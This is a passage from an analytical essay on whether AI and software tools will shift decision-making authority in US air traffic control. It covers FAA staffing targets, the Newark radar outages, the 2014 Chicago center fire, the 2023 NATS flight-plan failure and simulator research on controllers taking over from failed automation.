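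Daniels has supported the officials on the general point. At the April meeting he called technology a "force multiplier" that would bring no new competition for controllers, because it would handle more of the routine work while they did more of the critical work. The union was less enthusiastic about SMART itself, telling WVIA in September that it had played no part in designing or testing the tool and could not speak to its effect on the workforce. Dave Riley, who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years at the FAA, expects "another tool in the toolbox" and doubts that it will do much about the staffing shortage. So he agrees with the officials that authority will stay with people, but he doesn't share their enthusiasm for the tool.

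*The future of Air Traffic Management*, from IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, says that new working tools have seldom lived up to their promoters' claims. It also says that the industry has not decided what the controller's role is or will be. The second criticism is more troubling for the tools view, because a role that nobody has settled can change without anyone deciding to change it.

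In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to expect humans to keep their authority. They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. Methods may improve quickly in the laboratory, but organizations adopt them slowly because they have to change procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Adoption is slowest where errors are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI systems, and they treat the degree of control as something people can choose and enforce.

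Project Bluebird, a British research project, shows the gap between AI's capability and its authority. Its researchers have built a computer model of air traffic control in which AI directs every flight. The Week quotes the project's leader, Richard Cannon, as stressing that the system would have no authority over the routing of real aircraft. In the United States, a lack of regulations may widen that gap. Patrick Arnzen, who runs a flight training company and opposes ever giving a computer "the full reins", told Higgins that operators cannot deploy much of the available technology because regulations for it do not exist.

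This argument depends on institutions staying careful under pressure, but they are most tempted to hurry during a crisis. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that the FAA announced SMART's nationwide expansion a month after more than two dozen lawmakers asked it to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight.

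The people promising that human authority will not change also have interests of their own. Buckendorf's company holds an $875 million contract. Duffy needs Congress to pay for the rebuild, and outages strengthen his case. On the night of the nationwide ground stop in November 2026, he asked for $50 billion and warned that "you will have more of these", according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). He blamed old switches, routers and copper lines, but CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who traced the crash to a network update. Either way, the episode fits the tools view well, since Duffy responded to a failure by asking for better equipment.

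If only planning changes, the authority most in question is that of the FAA's traffic managers and the airline dispatchers, who plan flights with the pilots and would receive any new route that SMART suggests. A union representing more than 2,000 dispatchers began lobbying in the summer of 2026 to explain to lawmakers why their work matters for safety. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) quotes the union's leader, Delta dispatcher Jim Starnes, as saying that the tool's impact "remains to be seen". Officials have said a great deal about who will decide in the radar room, where they propose no change, but it is unclear whether dispatchers and traffic managers will keep a real choice in planning.

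### Five questions on which the views part

A determined supporter of any of these views could probably explain any outcome after the fact, so it helps to write down beforehand what each one predicts.

| Question | Drift | Reliance | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software replace missing staff? | Increasingly. The FAA will plan for fewer people as software takes on more tasks. | No. The FAA must hire people or cut flights. | Only at the margin. It eases the workload but fills no vacant position. |
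| Does software help in an outage? | Outages become a reason to give software more of the work. | Very little. Trained people get traffic down safely, then handle fewer flights. | Better lines and backups help most. Planning software can reduce the traffic. |
| What does the money buy? | Systems that take over choices, and later stand in for staff. | Controllers, training and spare equipment. | Radars, radios, cables and software that advises. |
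| Does advice become decision? | Yes, through habit, workload and lost practice. | No. Experienced staff keep the skill to refuse it. | No. People accept or reject each plan on its merits. |
| What did earlier crises do? | Each left machines with more of the deciding. | Each led back to more controllers, stricter procedures or less traffic. | Each paid for better equipment and left separation with controllers. |

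The FAA can hire people and buy equipment at the same time, so a new class of trainees or a new radar is weak evidence for any of the three views. Cases in which one remedy replaces another are more informative. When a shift is short of controllers, the agency can cut flights, or it can keep them and let software do more of the work. When it calculates how many controllers it needs, it can lower the number to account for the software or leave it unchanged.

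The hardest question to settle will be whether the software's advice becomes the decision in practice. Traffic managers will accept most recommendations from a good tool, but also from one they don't dare refuse, so the two are hard to tell apart in the first months. If the tools view is right, managers should reject plans when the software is wrong and still be able to plan a stormy afternoon without it. The drift view is hard to test because its supporters can always say the shift hasn't happened yet. It is testable only if signs of the shift appear along the way, such as the FAA citing software to justify a staffing cut, or managers having to explain themselves only when they reject a recommendation.

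## Can software make up for missing controllers?

In May 2026 the FAA cut the number of certified controllers it says it needs from 14,633 to 12,563. In the same announcement, it promised scheduling software to make better use of the controllers it already has (FAA, 2026). This looks like early evidence for the drift view, the prediction that the agency will use software to justify needing fewer people. Whether it is evidence depends on what the software does and how the FAA arrived at the lower number.

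### How large the shortage is

In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers and another 4,000 people in training, according to its workforce plan for 2026 to 2028. About 1,000 of those trainees had already been certified elsewhere and were learning the airspace of a new facility. The agency was about 3,600 certified controllers short of its old target and about 1,560 short of its new one, so the change of target cut the calculated shortage by more than half without anyone new qualifying.

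The existing staff cover the gap by working longer. Between 2013 and 2025, the FAA's overtime rate rose from 1.7% to 7.3%, and the cost rose from $53 million to $259 million. The average controller now works 167 hours of overtime a year, or about 21 extra eight-hour shifts, which is four times the 2013 figure, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing*. The workforce plan itself says that recent levels are far beyond any reasonable use of mandatory overtime, and that chronic overtime leads to fatigue, burnout and resignations.

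Most of the shortage comes from years when the FAA hired too few people. Automatic federal budget cuts in 2013 forced a long hiring freeze, and the agency hired 1,362 fewer people than planned from 2013 to 2015. Those recruits would be experienced controllers by now. A 35-day government shutdown that ended in early 2019 then delayed hiring and training, and the pandemic disrupted both again. Congress directed the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies, to review the shortage. Its report, *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), found that from 2013 to 2023 the FAA hired only about two thirds of the controllers its own staffing model called for.

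The FAA is now hiring quickly. It took on 2,028 trainees in fiscal 2025, the most since 2008, and planned for 2,200 in 2026. But it also expected to lose 1,711 people in 2026, most of them before they had qualified:

| Expected losses in fiscal 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Leaving the FAA Academy without completing it | 743 |
| Failing to certify at a facility | 208 |
| Retirements | 215 |
| Promotions | 212 |
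| Other transfers | 168 |
| Resignations, removals and deaths | 165 |

More than four trainees drop out for every controller who retires. Losses at the Academy alone equal about a third of the year's planned hires, and hiring and training together add fewer than 500 people.

The FAA has no trouble finding applicants. More than 16,450 people answered its vacancy announcements in fiscal 2024, when it hired 1,811, according to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025*. The limit is training, because the Academy in Oklahoma City can teach only as many students as it has instructors for, and each facility can absorb only so many trainees before their training slows. John (2026) notes in *'One of the highest-stress occupations'* that the FAA is also restricted to hiring U.S. citizens, while competitors from Australia to Qatar recruit abroad. Foreign controllers would bring experience,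 but they would still need local training.

The National Academies put the average time from a tentative job offer to full certification at 4.8 years or more in the en route centers. The average was 5.5 years at the largest terminal facilities, because most controllers there first work somewhere smaller. Someone who received an offer in 2026 might therefore not be fully certified at a busy approach control until 2031 or 2032.

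Software can help most directly by training controllers faster. The FAA is installing tower simulators across 117 facilities, and its 2025 plan cites a study that found they could cut certification time by up to 27%. A 27% cut would take about six months off a two-year course. That would be a real gain, but the actual saving may be much smaller, and tower simulators do little for trainees learning to work radar.

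Even with faster hiring, the FAA projects only 11,312 certified controllers by September 2028, about 1,250 below the new target. The agency nevertheless says the plan will "erase" the shortage. Counting the 1,060 previously certified controllers whom the FAA expects to be retraining at new facilities would almost close the gap. The FAA has also adopted a measure that gives trainees partial credit for the positions they can already work. This is reasonable, since they handle traffic, but it also makes the shortage look smaller.

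The FAA has also spread its controllers unevenly, which national totals don't show. About 30% of facilities are more than 10% below their staffing targets, and about 30% are more than 10% above. Bill Strickland, who chaired the National Academies committee, said in FLYING's *FAA ATC Workforce Plan Highlights Challenges in Ending Shortage* that every one of the 313 facilities has to be staffed. A spare controller in a quiet tower cannot take a shift at New York approach control without recertifying. Recertifying at a busier terminal facility typically takes about a year and a half, and few controllers choose to do it. On average, 218 controllers a year left overstaffed facilities, and only 45 of them went to understaffed ones.

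### Where the lower target came from

The workforce plan attributes the new target to a lower availability factor. This is the number of controllers the FAA must employ for each one it needs at work on a busy day. It has to be well above one because facilities operate seven days a week, while controllers work five and also take leave, attend training and go to meetings. The formula is:

availability factor = (paid hours ÷ hours available for traffic shifts) × (7 ÷ 5)

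The plan lowers the factor from 2.14 to 1.87. A facility that needs 100 controllers at work on a busy day must then employ 187 people instead of 214.

The old target of 14,633, used in the 2025 plan, came from a model that the FAA's air traffic managers had developed with the controllers' union. According to the National Academies, that model used the higher factor, 2.14. Replacing it with 1.87 lowers the target to about 12,790 (14,633 × 1.87 ÷ 2.14). The change of factor would therefore explain about 1,850 of the 2,070 controllers cut from the target, or nearly 90%.

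This fits the national total but not the targets for individual facilities. If the FAA had changed only the factor, every target would have fallen by about 13%. Instead, the target for New York approach control fell by 29%, from 226 to 160. The targets for Chicago O'Hare's tower and Nashville rose, from 73 to 88 and from 41 to 52.

A change of model fits these figures better. The FAA's finance staff have long used a model of their own, which produced a target of 12,242 for 2024. The two models count a controller's year differently:

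| | FAA's traditional model | Joint FAA and union model |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours a year | 2,087 | 2,087 |
| Hours set aside for training, meetings and other duties | 128 | 336 |
| Leave and other time not worked | 357 | 384 |
| Hours available for traffic shifts | 1,602 | 1,367 |
| Availability factor | 1.82 | 2.14 |
| National target for 2024 | 12,242 | 14,633 |

Raising the traditional model's factor from 1.82 to 1.87 brings its target to about 12,580, within 20 of the new target. The match may be partly luck, because the traffic forecast has changed since 2024 and some facilities' targets do not depend on the factor. Still, it suggests that the FAA went back to its traditional model and raised the factor slightly. The plan calls this a reduction because it compares the new factor with the joint model's higher one.

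Dividing each model's target by its factor gives similar numbers of controllers needed at work nationwide on a busy day, roughly 6,700 for the traditional model and 6,800 for the joint one. The models differ in how many people the FAA must employ to get that many to work. Almost 90% of the difference in hours comes from training, meetings and other duties away from traffic.

The union, NATCA, has a good argument against the traditional model, which relies on timekeeping records. A short-staffed facility may skip training to keep its positions open. The records then show few hours of training, so the model underestimates how much time controllers need for it. NATCA says the joint model avoids this by also using the leave that controllers earn and the duties that FAA orders and the union contract require. The National Academies agreed that the records are incomplete and heard evidence that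 some facilities had skipped or rushed training.

But the committee also thought that the joint model allowed too much time for other duties. It sets aside time for every hour of them, even though controllers can do some, such as online courses, during quiet periods. The traditional model counts 200 hours of other duties but assumes that 72 of them will fit into quiet periods, a figure the committee could not confirm either. The committee judged that 200 hours was probably too low and 336 probably too high. It recommended keeping the traditional model as a baseline, checking whether it allows enough time for other duties, and adjusting it with structured input from the facilities.

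If the FAA still calculates the factor in the same way and has not changed its allowance for leave, a factor of 1.87 provides about 168 hours for other duties. That is more than before but less than the 200 hours in the records, which the committee already considered too few. Certified controllers also have more newcomers to train. The FAA had about 3,500 trainees at its facilities in September 2025, a third more than in the year used to set the joint model's training hours, and it expects almost 4,500 by 2028.

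The union was angrier about the committee's report than these numbers alone would explain. NATCA's *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025) called the traditional model the "root cause" of the staffing crisis. When the FAA lowered its target a year later, the union repeated the charge and said that a similar plan 12 years earlier had led to the shortage, according to AvBrief's *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue*. But the model cannot be the main cause of the shortage if the FAA hired a third fewer people than it called for. A higher target might have helped the agency ask for more money, however, and its plans did not show a serious intention to reverse the losses until 2023 and 2024.

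The lower target has not yet reduced hiring. The FAA still plans to hire 2,200 people in fiscal 2026, 2,300 in 2027 and 2,400 in 2028, the same numbers as before the change. This suggests that the agency has not found a machine to do controllers' work. But a lower target could make it easier for Congress to cut hiring later, because fewer facilities would appear short-staffed.

### One more hour on position

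The lower target comes from a change in how the FAA counts hours, but the agency also cited software to justify it. Cooper reported in *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe* that the agency claimed modern staffing models and scheduling tools would let 2,000 fewer controllers do the job. The FAA's facilities do not have these tools yet. Local managers still schedule controllers and track their time by hand, and according to the workforce plan, it is "difficult to understand" why.

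The plan's second claim is that better scheduling could add enough capacity to meet the staffing target by raising average time on position to five hours per eight-hour shift. Time on position is the part of a shift that a controller spends handling traffic. The average fell from 4.68 hours in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025.

A facility that needs 100 hours of position time a day can cover it with 25 controllers working four hours each or 20 working five. Going from four hours to five therefore gives 25% more capacity from the same number of people. For 11,000 controllers, that is equivalent to adding 2,750, well above the 1,560 the FAA is short. In theory, about 4.6 hours a day each would be enough to close the gap, and controllers averaged slightly more than that in 2008.

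An hour gained at one facility or time of day cannot be used at another. A controller with a free hour at two in the afternoon does not help at six, when the evening flights arrive. Scheduling software can help by staggering start times so that more controllers are on shift during the peaks, and the FAA also wants to review its facilities' opening hours. But some of the free time is needed because someone has to be available when a colleague falls ill or a thunderstorm makes the traffic harder to handle.

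The records probably also overstate how much spare time controllers have. In 2025 they showed an average of 2.3 hours a shift as "available", meaning that the controller was neither handling traffic nor logged to another duty. The FAA says this figure excludes an hour for meals and breaks. The National Academies found that facilities may mistakenly log training and other duties as available time.

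One method in the FAA's own staffing model also caps average time on position at five hours by adding controllers to a facility. In the 2024 plan, this method determined the staffing target for 78% of the busiest facilities. But one passage in the new workforce plan sets a goal of more than five hours, which would exceed the cap used to calculate how many controllers those facilities need.

The case for better scheduling is strong. Overtime has risen even at facilities that are not short of staff, which suggests that managers are using some of their controllers' time badly. Many facilities also use rotating schedules in which each shift starts earlier than the last. Controllers often like these schedules because they get at least 80 hours off between working weeks, but the schedules leave too little time for sleep, especially before the midnight shift. Good software could enforce rest rules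 while matching shifts to traffic, which is hard to do by hand for a facility with 200 people.

In fiscal 2012 the FAA began testing scheduling software with the union, but in the 14 years since, it has not managed to put the software into general use. The drift view depends on software being easier to introduce than people are to hire and move. This case counts against that assumption, because the program only sets work schedules and the agency still could not introduce it.

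Schedules are hard to change because they determine when controllers see their families. In September 2026 Bedford was withholding part of a pay raise Congress had approved until the FAA made better use of its existing workforce, according to *Air traffic controllers are still waiting on 2.8% of their congressionally approved pay raise* (Wagner, 2026). *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October the FAA and the union agreed on a 2.8% raise together with new procedures for scheduling, time tracking and reassignment. The agreement may not satisfy everyone it covers. In *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*, Giaritelli (2026) heard from more than 400 people who identified themselves as FAA controllers and said the system was at a breaking point. They are a self-selected group, but a large one for this workforce.

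A scheduling program could take scheduling decisions away from local managers if they had to follow its rosters, and controllers would notice the change every week. But the program would not choose any aircraft's heading or altitude, and a person would still have to work every open position.

### What happens when people do not come to work

The only remedies the workforce plan lists for an understaffed facility are to reduce the number of aircraft, require overtime, or do both.

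The government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 tested both overtime and flight cuts. Federal funding lapsed on 1 October, and controllers had to work without pay for the 43 days that followed. Overtime depends on controllers coming to work, and more of them stayed away as the weeks passed. From 7 November the FAA required airlines to cut 4% of their flights at 40 of the country's busiest airports, and on 11 November it raised the cut to 6%. It had planned to reach 10% by 14 November, but funding returned on the night of 12 November and it went no further. It lowered the cut to 3% on 15 November and ended it on 17 November.

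At an airport with 1,000 affected flights a day, a 6% cut removes 60, which gives controllers less traffic to handle but cancels some travelers' trips. Both at Newark and during the shutdown, the FAA reduced the schedule to match the controllers available. This choice is weaker evidence for the reliance view than it may appear, because the agency had no software that could have separated aircraft in the controllers' place. The cuts therefore don't show what the FAA would do if it had such software.

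The shutdown also made the shortage worse. According to The Spokesman-Review, Bedford said that 400 to 500 trainees withdrew from training, about as many people as the FAA expected to add in all of fiscal 2026. Cooper reports that some controllers also quit for more stable jobs. That December, Bedford told Congress that the agency would "never catch up" under its existing structure, according to Fox News' *FAA unveils new air traffic controller hiring plan*.

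Short-staffed facilities have also used a remedy that the plan does not list, visual separation, which eases a controller's workload by making a pilot responsible for seeing and avoiding another aircraft. On the night of the collision near Reagan National Airport, the controller had the Army helicopter use visual separation from the airliner. Witnesses told federal accident investigators that low staffing had encouraged the tower to use this procedure, FLYING reports. In this case, the shortage shifted responsibility for separation from controllers to pilots rather than to software.

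### What machine separation would have to show

Project Bluebird, a British research project in which AI directs every flight in a simulation, comes much closer to doing a controller's job than any scheduling program. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of Britain's en route air traffic control. If an AI system can keep simulated aircraft apart, then software can choose headings and altitudes under the conditions its designers have modeled. A manager couldn't use that result to work out how many people to leave off the next day's shift.

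Under the FAA's traditional staffing model, software can lower the staffing target only if it reduces the number of positions that must be open. The FAA starts with the traffic and estimates how long a skilled controller takes over each task, such as speaking to a pilot or handing over a flight. It then calculates how many positions must be open in each quarter of an hour and how many shifts would cover them, and finally applies the availability factor.

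Modestly reducing each controller's work leads to a smaller staff only when two positions can be combined and one person can safely handle the traffic of both. Even this may not help at small facilities, because the FAA sets a minimum number of controllers for each day, however light the traffic.

Researchers would first have to measure whether controllers working with the software can handle more aircraft for a whole shift, including during bad weather and when pilots make unusual requests. A good average in a simulator is not enough, since the FAA staffs for busy days. Researchers would also have to test what happens when the software stops working. A controller who normally handles two sectors with its help would suddenly have to separate the traffic in both without it. The FAA would need to keep a second controller within reach or limit traffic to what one person can manage unaided, and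 either would remove much of the staffing benefit.

Before software could lower the FAA's target for controller staffing, the agency would have to change its staffing model. The estimates of how long tasks take date from 2008 for towers, 2009 for approach control and 2015 for en route centers. The National Academies found that neither the traditional nor the joint model accounts for new technology without revision. If a new tool halved controllers' workload, the target would stay the same until someone measured the tasks again. The lower target of 2026 is therefore not evidence that software has made controllers more productive at separating aircraft.

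Project Bluebird also concentrates on en route traffic. En route centers account for about 40% of the FAA's new staffing target. The rest is in towers and approach control facilities, where aircraft are closer together, change altitude and direction more often, and have less time to recover from a mistake. Area C is one of these facilities, so software that could separate en route traffic would not fill its vacant positions.

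## Would more automation have helped when the screens went dark?

To help during the April 2025 blackout, a computer would have had to know where the aircraft were and get headings to the pilots, but radar and radio contact had both been lost. With that information and a way to reach the pilots, it might have used the 90 seconds to redirect every aircraft in the area. That possibility makes an outage look like a better argument for automation than a staff shortage does, as does the effect on staff. At least five controllers took 45 days of trauma leave afterwards, Muntean reported in *Air traffic controllers lose radar and radio contact with planes*.

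### Software needs the same lines

Like a controller, separation software needs recent positions for every aircraft and a way to send instructions to pilots. In April 2025, the line that carried the radar picture to Philadelphia failed, and controllers lost their radios at the same time. A program running in Philadelphia would have had increasingly outdated positions and no way to send instructions.

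A program could estimate each aircraft's position from its last known speed and heading, probably better than a controller could from memory. But suppose two arrivals are 3 nautical miles apart on the same path, both flying at 250 knots. If the one in front slows to 180 knots and the one behind keeps its speed, the gap closes at 70 knots and shrinks to 1.25 miles after 90 seconds. Even if a program had predicted this perfectly, it could not have sent the second pilot an instruction to slow down.

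The program might instead have run on Long Island, next to the STARS computer that tracked Newark's traffic. It would then have kept its radar data, but it would still have needed a working radio path, and controllers in Philadelphia could not have seen what it was doing. Controllers on Long Island with the same radio path could also have kept working, so the benefit would have come from the location rather than the automation.

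Three changes would make software more useful in an outage, and all of them would help controllers as well:

- Independent data paths. If radar data and radio reach a facility by several routes, one broken line does not matter much. Philadelphia's new fiber paths did not prevent the September 2026 failure, however, as AVweb notes.
- Processing at several sites. A second computer in another city could take over if the first one failed or lost its lines, provided it had its own radar feeds and radio links.
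- Data links to the cockpit. Controllers or software could send written instructions to pilots when voice radio fails. This helps only if the messages do not travel over the same broken line, and pilots still need time to read and follow them.

Some automation helped at Newark. Duffy credits a software upgrade with preventing a third blackout, but the upgrade dealt only with the connection and made no decisions about aircraft.

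Amanda Simpson's proposal for aircraft to separate themselves is the main exception to this argument. Aircraft that exchange positions directly can keep doing so when a cable on the ground is cut. Airliners already carry a last-resort version of this, a collision avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. It can prevent a collision without help from the ground, but it cannot put 15 arrivals in order for one runway. Outages are a reasonable argument for developing onboard separation further, but a much weaker one for putting separation software in the same radar rooms that lost their data.

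### What controllers and pilots did

Newark controllers were directing about 16 aircraft when their screens went black on 28 April, according to Muntean. AccuWeather's *Inside the multi-day meltdown at Newark airport* cites a figure of 15 to 20 from the tracking site Flightradar24. On the recordings, a United Airlines pilot repeatedly asks for clearance to land and gets no answer, and another pilot asks, "Approach are you there?"

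AviationPros' *Newark Controllers Fear for Safety at Airport* quotes the controller who finally answered a pilot: "We lost our radar, so just stay on the arrival and maintain 6,000." An arrival is a published route toward the airport, so a pilot who stays on it at 6,000 feet is fairly predictable even to a controller who cannot see the aircraft.

Procedural separation works on the same principle. Without radar, controllers keep aircraft apart by giving them different routes, altitudes or times, and pilots report their positions by radio. This is safe, but it takes up a lot of airspace. Two jets flying the same route at 480 knots, ten minutes apart, are 80 nautical miles from each other, while en route controllers with radar can let them fly as close as 5 miles apart. Procedural separation also requires a working radio, so the Newark controllers could not begin it while their frequencies were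 dead.

Other people helped by keeping traffic away. An approach controller refused a small aircraft permission to enter the busy airspace around Newark, ended its radar service and told the pilot to call the tower when closer. Controllers in Newark's tower, who still had their own radios, stopped departures. In Fox News' *HEAR IT* (2025), one of them tells a pilot that approach control has no frequencies and that three of its four radar screens have gone black. Asked how long the delay will last, another replies, "I have no idea." The FAA then halted departures to Newark from other airports, as Sweeney and Ali reported in *Newark airport outage last week lasted 60-90 seconds, ATC screens went dark* (2025). About half of the flights the controllers had been handling diverted.

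The blackout on 9 May came before dawn, when traffic was light. A controller told the crew of FedEx 1989, which had just taken off for Boston, "our scopes just went black again", and sent them to another frequency, where other controllers could take over. Another controller told a private pilot that if contact failed again, the pilot should stay at or above 3,000 feet until past Morristown, New Jersey, and then leave the approach area, according to FOX Business' *Another Newark air traffic control outage confirmed, FAA lifts construction-related ground stop*.

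Pilots also have rules for losing radio contact. In the United States, a pilot who can fly visually should continue to do so and land as soon as practicable. A pilot in cloud flies the last assigned route, at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for that part of the route. The rules make the aircraft's path predictable, so controllers can move other aircraft out of its way.

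The rules for lost radio contact work best when one aircraft has a broken radio. When a whole facility loses contact, many pilots may have to follow the rules at once, and nobody in that facility can clear a path for them. But the pilots' own radios still work, so they can call a tower or another facility. At Newark, the human fallback depended heavily on the equipment at those other facilities not failing at the same time.

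These methods can get a small number of aircraft through 90 seconds, but they cannot keep a major airport running for a day. On 21 September 2026 the Philadelphia facility was without radar or communications for hours, according to Funk (2026), in *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems*. No commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. until just after 5:20 p.m., and airlines canceled more than 600 flights there. Boston temporarily stopped accepting flights because it was receiving so many diversions. (Duffy blamed an Amtrak crew for cutting the backup line, while Amtrak pointed to a New Jersey Transit crew.)

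The reliance view is right that people made the traffic safe, but they did so by stopping it. Without radar and radio, neither controllers nor separation software could have kept Newark open. Planning software elsewhere in the country might have helped reroute flights around the closed airspace, since it would not have depended on Philadelphia's lines. That could have reduced delays, but it would not have enabled aircraft to land at Newark.

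### A fire in Chicago and a faulty flight plan in Britain

Official reviews have examined two larger failures in detail. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient at Chicago* (2015) covers a fire that cut off an en route center. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, covers a software failure that happened while the cables were working.

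| | Chicago, September 2014 | Britain, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | One center's telecommunications | Both copies of a flight plan program |
| How long it lasted | 17 days until normal operations | About 7 hours of flight limits |
| Work by hand | Waits of 20 to 30 minutes to depart Midway | About 60 flight plans an hour, against a usual 800 |
| Estimated cost | More than $350 million for airlines and others | £75 million to £100 million |

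On 26 September 2014 a contract employee deliberately set fire to telecommunications equipment at the Chicago center, in Aurora, Illinois. The center's main and backup lines reached the building by separate routes, but the equipment for both was close together inside. Without these connections, the center's ERAM system could not provide air traffic services, and more automation in the same building would have had the same problem.

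The center had written its contingency plan for short outages. Neighboring facilities rerouted high-altitude flights and increased the distance between them, and the main Chicago airports stopped departures. The plan allowed only non-radar routes, on which pilots do their own navigation. These routes could not keep up with demand, so the staff discarded the plan and divided the center's airspace among the approach control facilities below it and the neighboring centers in Cleveland, Minneapolis, Kansas City and Indianapolis.

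They had to start from a 2008 map. The FAA had stopped requiring centers to plan for such transfers in 2009, because previous outages had never lasted more than a few hours or disabled every major system at once. It had set up a spare center in New Jersey instead, but that center still used an older computer system than Chicago's, and the FAA said it would have needed at least four weeks to prepare it.

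The neighboring controllers did not know Chicago's airspace, so about 180 Chicago controllers traveled to help them. The Chicago controllers also helped enter flight data by hand, because the fire had stopped the computers from exchanging flight plans. At Midway, a controller had to ask each pilot for the aircraft type, altitude and route, write them on a paper strip, type them into the computer and then telephone Chicago approach control. FAA officials called the lack of automatic flight plan transfer the biggest obstacle to providing service. The inspector general added that so much manual work increased the risk of errors.

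The Chicago fire is therefore a good argument for one kind of automation, software that can move flight plans, radar data and radio frequencies between facilities. The FAA drew a similar conclusion in its review. AIN's *FAA Plans Improved Response Following Chicago Center Fire* (2014) reports that officials wanted to speed up work on common voice switches and shared data systems. Progress was slow. More than two years after the fire, the inspector general still considered the FAA unprepared for some major outages, according to AIN's *DOT Watchdog* (2017).

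Separation software could have had an advantage in Chicago, because a copy in Cleveland would not have had to travel or learn the airspace from a colleague. But it would have been no more ready than the spare center unless engineers had already loaded Chicago's routes and procedures and connected it to radars and radios that covered the area. In 2014 the four neighboring centers had to modify their existing software before it could even monitor Chicago's airspace.

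The British failure began on 28 August 2023 with a valid plan for an airline flight from Los Angeles to Paris through British airspace. NATS, the British air traffic control provider, used a program to find the British part of each route and pass it to controllers. European software had already added to this plan extra waypoints, which are named points along the route.

The program had to find the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan, then tried Deauville, in northern France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake, in North Dakota. The program matched the two, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace long before it entered.

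The designers had set the program to shut down when it found an error like this, so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. A backup took over, processed the same flight plan and shut down as well. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies and stood in separate rooms, but they ran the same software, so the backup protected NATS against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the code. None of the more than 15 million flight plans the program had previously processed contained this combination of waypoints.

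Controllers still had their radar and radios, and their system already held flight data for the next four hours. Staff had to do the remaining work on seven terminals, which NATS normally used to correct the few plans that the program rejected. They concentrated on updating the plans of flights already in the air, because a controller relying on an old route or altitude could make a dangerous decision.

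To reduce new data, Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, limited flights through British airspace. The limit was 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. It applied only to departures from Europe and nearby regions, since flights from farther away were already in the air. NATS began easing the limits at 15:24 and lifted the last at 18:03, though some of the more than 700,000 people affected had problems for days. The panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure.

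The panel also asked whether NATS should have had more people ready to enter flight plans. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, available around the clock during the busiest seven months, could do 80% of the program's work for £10.75 million a year. The 2023 failure cost at least £75 million, so the extra staff might save money if a failure of that size happened every five years and they prevented nearly all of the loss. But NATS argued that so much typing would produce an unacceptable number of errors. The panel agreed that a full manual backup was not justified on safety or cost grounds, though it wanted NATS to look for smaller improvements.

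British controllers kept their authority over separation throughout, and no decisions about an aircraft's heading or altitude had moved to a machine. But air traffic control still depended heavily on software, because NATS and the panel had accepted that people could not do the program's work at close to its normal speed.

### Taking over from software that fails

Controllers in Chicago and Britain were already keeping aircraft apart themselves, so they never had to take that job over from software. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that no operational system automates controllers' decisions, despite more than 50 years of research. The evidence on whether controllers could take over from such a system therefore comes from simulators.

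Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with a tool that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. The simulation used "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would do much of the work of keeping aircraft apart and controllers would step in when necessary. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without it.

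This result is worrying because the participants were professionals who still made all the decisions themselves, yet they were more successful at finding the conflict without the tool. But it concerns one conflict in a simulation of a system that controllers do not use today, so we cannot infer from it how often they would miss a conflict in ordinary traffic.

A newer experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), compared two degrees of automation by giving 204 university students a simplified air traffic task. For half of the students, software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Each student faced 30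 conflicts over three half-hour sessions, and the software failed on the same six in both groups.

The students who had only highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster. They had to keep judging distances throughout the session, while the others could mostly watch. Participants also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them. In a radar room, a failure in busy airspace would raise a controller's workload just when the controller most needed to resolve conflicts.

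Griffiths and colleagues compare their result with Onnasch and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, which found a similar pattern. As software does more, people's routine performance improves and their workload falls, but they understand the situation less well and are worse at taking over. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Some experiments have not found it, and the role of trust is particularly unclear. In the 2025 study, participants caught more of the conflicts the software missed when they trusted it more than usual, but in an earlier study by the same group, rising trust had made people slower to respond.

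Students with less than an hour of training on the main task are also poor substitutes for certified controllers. The students typically had eight aircraft on the screen, flying straight lines at constant speeds, and software that failed one time in five. The FAA would not knowingly install software that unreliable. Much more reliable software might create a different problem, because a controller who sees one failure a year gets very little practice at noticing failures.

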